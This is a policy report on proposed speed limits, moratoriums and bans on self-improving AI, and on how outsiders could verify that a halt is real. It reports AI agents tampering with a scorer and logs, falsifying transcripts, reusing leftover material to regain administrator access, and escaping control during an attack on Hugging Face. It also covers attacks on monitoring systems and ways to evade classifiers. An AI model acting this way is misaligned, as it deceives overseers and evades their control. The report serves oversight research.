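| Agents falsify the safety tests of the next model | Hypothetical, though agents tried to tamper with the scorer and logs in July | A bug in the testing software |
| Training reinforces forbidden behaviour | OpenAI reported it after the July incident | None in that case |
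| A model uses access that another model's agents left behind | OpenAI reported it on its own systems in July | None in that case |

The first incident would make a fairly good event trigger because a company can define it precisely. For example, the rule might allow only two named people to change the reward settings of a large training run. If the log shows any other change, the run stops and the agents that had access to it stop working on training until an outsider has compared the settings with the approved version. Human carelessness would probably cause most alarms. The disruption would be modest, however, because the rule stops only one run, and the company would improve its records. The log would have to be kept where the agents could not alter it. In July, agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, although these falsifications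 were easily noticed tests of the method.

To use an unexplained jump in capability as a trigger, a company would have to write down its forecast before training ends, since people easily find reasons for a result once they know it. Suppose the forecast for a test of research skill is 60 to 66 points, and the new model scores 75. Staff would first check for leaked answers and cheating, then for ordinary causes such as additional computing power. The model could not work on its successor until they found the cause. This trigger would miss even a dangerous acceleration if it was steady and correctly forecast, so it can only supplement a limit on the overall pace.

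The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that would suit such an inquiry. METR wants outsiders to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly, whether specific training runs reinforced it, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore often end before the investigators had an answer, so a trigger that halts work should allow the halt to last until they have one.

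The last incident in the table is easy to overlook because no weights changed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Locking down the weights of the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this, because the material was stored elsewhere. A company that stops a model after such an incident therefore also has to search shared files, code and training data for what the model left behind, before another model starts work on the same systems.

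## What proposed speed limits, moratoriums and bans would forbid

By December 2026, proposals to restrict self-modifying AI differed widely in what they would forbid. The mildest would bar developers from using a new model for AI research for two or three months, while the strictest would end frontier training worldwide, along with much of the research that supports it. Several prominent appeals forbid nothing yet, because their signatories want governments or companies to work out the terms first.

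### A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei made a speed limit on self-improvement one of five principles for a future US law. In the passage that Häggström reproduces, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, which could use the new model for safety work from the start.

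The wait ends when the time runs out, unless the agency extends it, and the company doesn't have to show that the model is safe to use on its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a wait gives human researchers time to examine a new model. Another of the five principles would require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally, but that assessment need not happen during the wait.

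If each generation must wait *w* days before it can improve the next, there can be at most 365/*w* generations in a year. That is about 26 with a wait of 14 days (the period Anthropic has adopted for itself), 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. This limit applies to a chain in which each model helps to build the next, not to the total number of models a company can train, because models that have finished their wait can go on working.

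Most developers would not reach the ceiling today, so the practical effect depends on how fast research already moves. Let *b* be the number of days that the next generation would take if researchers could use the new model from the first day, and let *s* again be how many times as fast research goes with the new model. As with the 14-day rule, work with the old model makes up for part of the wait. Unless researchers can finish the whole job with it in that time, one generation takes

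*b* + *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

The table applies this to two invented cases. In the slow case, a generation takes 120 days and each new model makes research 20% faster. In the fast case, a generation takes 20 days and each new model makes research five times as fast.

| Generations per year | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Fast case | 18 | 12 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
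| Ceiling | None | 26 | 6 | 4 |

In the slow case, a 60-day wait delays each generation by only ten days. In the fast case, it cuts 18 generations a year to about five. The rule would change little at first and start to limit development if progress began to run away. Amodei wants it for that purpose, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying that it would "prevent it from accelerating out of control". People who think progress is already too fast will find the rule far too weak.

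The word "significantly" could weaken it further. Suppose the agency decides that a gain of five points on a capability index is significant. A company that finished a new model every month, each three points better than the last, would never have to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed the full waiting period, much as the FDA guards against gradual decline in retrained devices.

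If a company sells its new model during the wait, a rival frontier developer presumably could not use it to improve its own next model, but a small company not covered by the law could, and might publish or sell what it learned. This loophole is probably tolerable while small companies lack the computing power to test ideas at scale, but it would grow if research came to depend less on large experiments.

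Amodei's fifth principle received less attention than the waiting period but is stricter. It would let authorities block the training or release of a model that exceeds a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. The block would have no time limit and would apply whether people or AI had done the research. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. He suggests CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing, but he proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell whether the law would have stopped any existing model.

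### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared. It proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could not build a model beyond each of a series of capability thresholds until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. Every frontier developer would follow the same standards, which the companies would agree on among themselves. The proposal gives governments no specific role.

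Each limit would last until developers met the conditions for passing it. OpenAI's first condition concerns monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. The broader limit might last much longer, because OpenAI thinks people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety grows "and as human capabilities expand", according to the paraphrase in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Neither he nor OpenAI explains how to measure the gap between a model and people. He calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

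The company does have a candidate for comparing models with one another. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a measure called perplexity. To calculate it, testers give a model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability that the model assigned to each token that really came next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

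log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower is better. Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 90%, 50%, 20% and 40%. Its log-perplexity is 0.83 and its perplexity about 2.3, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 90%, 60%, 30% and 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of about 1.9.

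Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase. The third column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability a model assigned to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
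| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences in score look small for such large changes in ability, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is part of Pachocki's case for a limit. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He would like companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But he has set neither the limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

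He also concedes four weaknesses. The first is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies test on different texts, train on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 80 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second looks much worse. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove this difference. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces Suleyman's announcement that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test. The scores were comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test and both companies split text the same way.

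Second, perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator would have to tell a company to stop because of a number that isn't tied to any particular danger. Third, the best achievable score is unknown, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If that score is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.05 removes half of what remains. Limits at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger leaps in ability.

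Perplexity's most serious weakness as the basis for a limit is probably that, like the pretraining loss Anthropic published, it misses what reinforcement learning adds, such as reasoning skills. Mowshowitz notes that the underlying pretrained models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of that period, including the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI wants to use perplexity together with other evaluations, which would have to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

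A limit would also change companies' incentives. Until now they have wanted the lowest score they could get, but a company close to the limit would want a slightly higher one. It could get that by choosing a harder test text or by leaving some training for a later stage that the score doesn't capture. The score has been reliable inside OpenAI because researchers there were trying to improve it, but it might not stay reliable as a legal or contractual limit.

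One advantage of applying the proposal to self-improvement is that nobody has to work out how much of a model was the work of AI. Pachocki thinks the greater danger is a burst of AI discoveries about pretraining, which could come as soon as 2027, and that the usual focus on how far AI has replaced researchers misses it. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to earlier research and spending on compute, but says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. A limit on the score would stop a model built on such a burst of discoveries even if people still directed the research. But AI could keep accumulating discoveries while everyone waits, so the first model after the limit rises might be a very large step forward.

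### Appeals for the means to slow down

Unlike either of these proposals, the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" would forbid nothing. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't require anyone to slow down now, and it doesn't define how slow would be slow enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but want the option of one.

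In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggest how pacing could work. They would first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The proposal would not forbid any research. The researchers aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry that without preparation a backlash could lead to cruder measures such as broad bans on new data centres. An incentive would be easier to pass than a prohibition, but a company that expects self-improvement to decide the AI race would need a very large one to change course.

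Anthropic had already described a joint pause in June, in the essay that reported how much of its code Claude writes. It would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in multiple countries "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026), so an agreement among American companies alone would not qualify. According to Dawn (2026), the participants would also need rules for what starts and ends the pause, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic did not propose these rules but planned to bring together officials, researchers and rival companies to discuss them.

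A pause would forbid AI development at or near the frontier, which is much broader than forbidding the use of one new model in research. Anthropic argued that a company could pause alone immediately but would accomplish much less, because another would take the lead. The June text is hard to reconcile fully with Amodei's statement in November that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause could be infeasible because nobody has met the June conditions, but if it is also undesirable, it isn't clear that Anthropic would join one after they were met.

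On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The US, China, Britain and France were not on the list, so it lacked the governments with the most direct power over the leading developers.

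The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would prompt governments to meet but would not itself halt development. The leaders have not said where the thresholds should be.

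### Calls to limit or stop self-improvement

Three days later, during the UN General Assembly, the AI governance organisations CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), headed "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". They address it to governments and link it to a campaign for international "red lines" (things that no AI developer or user may do) that had begun at the General Assembly a year earlier. "Limiting" could mean anything from a waiting period to a near-total ban.

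The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had been more specific about duration. According to Brakel, he asked countries to press companies to limit self-modifying AI immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. Unlike a waiting period, which expires even if researchers have learned nothing, this moratorium could last for decades if the research fails. Someone would have to decide when the research had succeeded, and companies and campaigners would probably disagree.

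Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, went further in September. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that he wrote "we must pause recursive self improving AI" and said in the accompanying video that "we need to stop, ban" it. By calling for both a pause and a ban, he left the duration open. He described the target as an AI that can improve itself and exceed human capability so that people lose control. If the ban applied only to AI that met all of these conditions, it would cover little or nothing that companies do today. He also wants civil and criminal liability, which would apply to illegal acts by AI whether or not it can improve itself.

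How much these appeals would cover depends on how RSI is defined. The Future of Life Institute describes it as "AI that can build itself", which nobody has yet, while Amodei's broader definition includes work that every frontier company already does.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban a kind of AI system, however it was made. According to Common Dreams, Casar wrote on the evening Amodei's second essay appeared that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it. The ban would not expire after a waiting period or lift when a safety milestone was met, so Congress would have to repeal or amend it.

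The effect of such a law depends heavily on how it defines the systems it covers. Casar speaks of AI that people cannot control, while Common Dreams describes the wider demand as a ban on systems "that can exceed human capabilities". A definition based on ability would cover some safe systems, such as chess programs, unless it required superiority across many fields. A definition based on control would cover some weaker systems with bad safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped control for several days, although no one at OpenAI considered them superintelligent.

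Both definitions describe the finished system, and a law that prohibited only the finished system would apply after the dangerous step. To apply earlier, it would have to forbid training runs that seem likely to produce superintelligence. Courts would then have to judge forecasts of what a run would produce, and a company could sincerely forecast that its next model would fall just short of superintelligence.

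A ban on superintelligence would leave much more research legal than a ban on self-improvement. AI could design chips, write training code and run experiments as long as the resulting systems fell short of superintelligence. This would protect useful work, but it would also let companies get very close to superintelligence with very efficient methods. A single violation or theft could then let someone build it quickly.

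### The draft treaty's limits on compute and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid this problem by stopping work far below the line. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations in total). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal if inspectors could monitor them. The limits would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues don't expect to happen soon.

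A thousand chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would reach the upper limit in about 29 days. The limit is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so it would rule out new models anywhere near the scale of today's frontier. People could still use many existing AI applications.

A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If researchers make training three times as efficient every year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model that once took 9 × 10²⁴. The limit would weaken faster if AI were allowed to look for more efficient methods. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive provision in any of the proposals, because it restricts ideas and small experiments as well as large computers,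 so even a researcher with a laptop could violate it.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is almost the reverse of Amodei's approach. Amodei dislikes caps on compute and would let companies train ever more capable models if safety kept up. The treaty would stop large training runs first and rely on inspectors to track chips, because large amounts of computing are easier to detect than dangerous abilities.

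### The same task under each definition

An ordinary piece of work shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose that a frontier model finished training 30 days ago. An agent running on it rewrites some of its successor's training code so that the training run needs 5% less compute. An engineer reads the change, understands it and approves it.

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Who is bound | What ends it | Is the task allowed? |
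|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much better new model to improve later frontier models | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | No, until the wait is over |
| OpenAI's limits | Passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Frontier developers, by agreement | Proof of safeguards, then a higher limit | Yes, if the successor stays within the limit |
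| "Pacing the Frontier" | None yet | Nobody | Not applicable | Yes |
| Anthropic's joint pause | Development at or near the frontier | Laboratories in several countries | Rules still to be agreed | Probably not |
| Heads of state's call | None yet, though tests would come before deployment | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Yes |
| Civil society statement and Türk's request | Some or all RSI | Companies, through governments | For Türk, research that makes RSI safe | Depends on the definition of RSI |
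| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI | Those subject to US law | Repeal | Yes, unless it helps to create such a system |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Member states and those under their jurisdiction | Evidence that development can continue safely | No, if it advances frontier training |

The engineer's approval makes little difference. Under the waiting period, the agent breaks the rule on day 30 even if an engineer checks every line, although the previous model could legally have written the same code. Approval also makes no difference under OpenAI's limits or the Sanders and Casar bill, because they apply to the resulting system.

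Approval matters most if a rule prohibits only full RSI. Under such a rule, the task is clearly legal, but it would be harder to classify if the agent made 4,000 such changes and the engineer approved each after ten seconds. A ban on full RSI would need a standard for review, such as a limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day or random checks on whether reviewers can explain what they approved. Without a standard, a company could comply by having someone approve every change without reviewing it.

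The purpose of the code can be just as hard to establish. If the faster code also speeds up the training of small models for safety experiments, the company could present it as safety work, which the waiting period exempts. Under the sensible reading, the agent could write the code and the safety team could use it, but the capability team would have to wait. That works only if the company keeps the two teams' code separate for up to three months, but frontier companies usually share such code to save work.

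The waiting period's definition is easier to apply to a single task than the others that forbid something now done every day. An inspector would need to know which model did the work, when it finished training and what the output was for. The first two are matters of record. By contrast, OpenAI's limit requires a reliable score for the successor, and the bill requires a judgement about superintelligence. The treaty's research ban is the broadest, because it would cover the 5% improvement even if no AI had been involved.

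## How outsiders could check that a halt is real

A company's promise to stop or wait reassures its rivals and the public only if outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping it. This is feasible for a large training run, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Self-improvement is much harder to observe, because people can work on it with models they already have, using few chips, and the result looks like ordinary programming.

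*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that governments could use to check whether AI developers are obeying a ban on certain research. Scher helped write the draft treaty that would impose such a ban, so he has an interest in showing that it could work, but he admits that several of the methods aren't ready. He ranked the methods by informal judgement rather than trials.

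### Small experiments and familiar code

Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The median advance took around 10²¹ operations (FLOP) in total. Eight chips can do that in under four days if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size worldwide.

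A company under a halt would probably keep selling its existing models, as the draft treaty allows. Its chips would then mostly run inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers. An agent that works out a better training method is also doing inference. Inspectors might tell training from inference by measuring power use and memory traffic, but these measurements would hardly distinguish an agent designing the next model from one helping a customer with a spreadsheet. Someone would have to read the model's output to tell those two apart.

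Even outsiders who read a code change may not be able to tell whether it violates the halt. For example, an agent might rewrite a matrix multiplication routine to make answering customers cheaper. Training uses the same arithmetic, so the change may also make the next model cheaper to train, even if the engineer who approved it was thinking only of customers.

Practitioners report that many ideas work well in small tests but poorly in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important advances depends on the size of the training run. A secret project with eight chips could therefore produce promising ideas, but it would struggle to find out which of them matter without a much larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

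The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also small. Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to track. This advantage will shrink as AI agents take over more of the research, since agents are easy to copy and small ones can run on consumer hardware. A secret project would then need computing power but hardly any experts. Monitoring AI systems closely would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

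### Accounting for chips and compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking AI chips because they are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. Member states would look for existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence and inspections, and would track new ones from production onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later make some of these inspections unnecessary.

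At the same rate of useful work as before, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the treaty requires monitoring, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, at which it prohibits training. So the limit on unmonitored clusters works well against secret large training runs. But that limit is also twice the capacity that was enough for about half of the advances in Barnett's study. Someone could do that kind of research on a legal cluster without causing any discrepancy in the chip accounts.

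Inspectors who count chips and measure workloads learn how much computing is happening and roughly what kind. They miss small clusters and any data centre a government has hidden. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could run both the experiments and the AI agents that design them. Physical access exposes more company secrets than counting chips, which exposes few. Inspectors on site could see, for example, how a company connects its chips and divides them between projects. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

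Inspectors could still make secret discoveries less useful. Under one of the methods Scher rates most highly, anyone who wants to train a model on a large monitored cluster first submits the code, and a reviewer checks it for relevant methods that were unknown before the halt. A team that had found a better algorithm on eight hidden chips could then not use it on these clusters, where it would matter most. But the team could keep the algorithm until the halt ended, and the reviewer would need a list of everything companies knew when the halt began. Much of that list would be trade secrets, which is one reason Scher wants software rather than people to review the code.

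### Records of model use and automated code review

A classifier can check the requests existing models receive, the tools they use and the answers they give for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already do this to catch customers who break their rules. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but much harder to prove to an inspector that the classifier covers every chip. Users can also disguise their work, for example by splitting a new training method into twenty harmless-looking programming exercises and putting the answers together by hand.

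These records are more revealing than chip counts because they contain customers' private conversations and the company's research ideas, often in the researchers' own words. The usual suggestion is to have software read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a person.

Inspectors also need to trust the records. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. It later found weaknesses in OpenAI's system too. Both companies had built these systems for their own protection and wanted them to work. A company that wanted gaps in its records could presumably create them more easily than an agent could. One remedy is a signed ledger, in which the company regularly deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and logs. If anyone changes an entry later,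 the fingerprint no longer matches, but the ledger can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

Automated code review applies the same idea to software. An AI system reads a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports to the inspector only whether something breaks the rules. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without disclosing the algorithm. It misses code on machines it cannot reach. Scher adds that the inspector has to know that the review takes place every time it should, and that the reviewing system has to be competent, hard to trick and honest.

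The competence of AI agents is a problem at present. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those agents were reading transcripts rather than code, and nobody was trying to mislead them. In a dispute over a halt, an error could let a violation go unnoticed or lead to a false accusation against a rival country.

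### Interviews, whistleblowers and stings

Interviews complement records because people can explain what a line of code was for. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher would extend this to AI researchers and officials. An interviewer can compare several people's accounts of the same project and ask about work that never reached the logs. People can lie, though, and those who know only a small part of a project may not realise that it is forbidden. US intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. An interview can also expose almost any secret, because nobody knows in advance what the employee will say. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the presence of an official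 from that country could also discourage frank answers.

A cheaper variant is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher concedes that this would not work against a highly competent cheat. Still, a company that lied would have to involve more people, any of whom might later report it.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers people who report violations 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state or company that cheats on an AI halt may be able to do much worse to an informant than fire them, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A good whistleblower can show an inspector exactly where to look. But if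 a few loyal people run the project and AI agents do the rest, there may be nobody to come forward. A whistleblower may also hand over far more confidential material than the inspector needs.

In a sting, investigators pose as criminals to see who will cooperate. They might offer a researcher a job in a secret laboratory, or ask a chip owner to rent out chips without telling the authorities. Stings expose few company secrets. They mainly catch people willing to join a new project, and miss projects that recruit only trusted insiders. They would also make honest researchers suspicious of ordinary job offers. A milder version might be more useful for checking a single company's pause. With management's consent, an evaluator could ask an engineer to run a forbidden job and see whether the software blocks it or a colleague reports it.

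Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these methods for surveillance or political repression. The risk is greatest with intelligence gathering and monitoring employees' computers, and fairly small with whistleblower channels.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can combine several of these methods by reading the logs and then asking staff about them in person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He wanted them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He called this step the key to checking any promise to slow down.

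Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control in the negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

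According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may generally talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those for METR's separate review of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, in which the company could redact anything not already public.

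Model architecture is the one technical area that the evaluators cannot examine, so they could miss important evidence of self-improvement. If a new model designed a better architecture for its successor, the clearest evidence of its contribution would be in that architecture.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

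In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement with METR but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of experience, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He seems right about a general audit, but six people may be enough to check one well-defined promise. Critics have also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, while banks cannot choose their examiners.

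Evaluators who help protect the public can also leak developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within METR. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that knows the secrets of several frontier developers is an obvious target, and the more access evaluators have, the more damage a breach of their security could do.

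### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a much narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's | No approval needed, but narrow redactions |
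| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
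| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Reports planned |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

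ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is substantial access by past standards. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

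Critics instead compared OpenAI's program with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, adds that the company may in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

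Apollo's rules on conversations would make it hard for an employee to report a broken promise. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but an employee who feared for their job would already have had to identify themselves.

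Some employees have reason for that fear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks this may discourage others from talking, whether or not the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why there was any negotiation when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

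Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap is a more serious problem for verifying a halt than the lack of Slack access. Even if Apollo did excellent work on whether models deceive their developers, the public would still not know whether a pause had taken place.

OpenAI is right that nobody has settled what good access means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose a common way to describe the types and levels of access, which would at least let outsiders compare companies' promises.

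### A worked check of a 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a useful test case because it is short, public and fairly precise. Suppose a company with the same rule finishes training a model on 1 March and says it first used the model for capability research on 15 March. To confirm this, an embedded evaluator has to establish four facts.

| Fact | Record | What the record cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
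| When training ended | Job logs and dated fingerprints of the weights | Which stage of training counts as the end |
| Whether the model advances the frontier | Test scores for this model, earlier ones and competitors' released models | Whose frontier counts, and how large a gain is enough |
| Every research use of the model | Logs of requests, compared with chip-hours | Whether somebody used an unrecorded copy or saved output |
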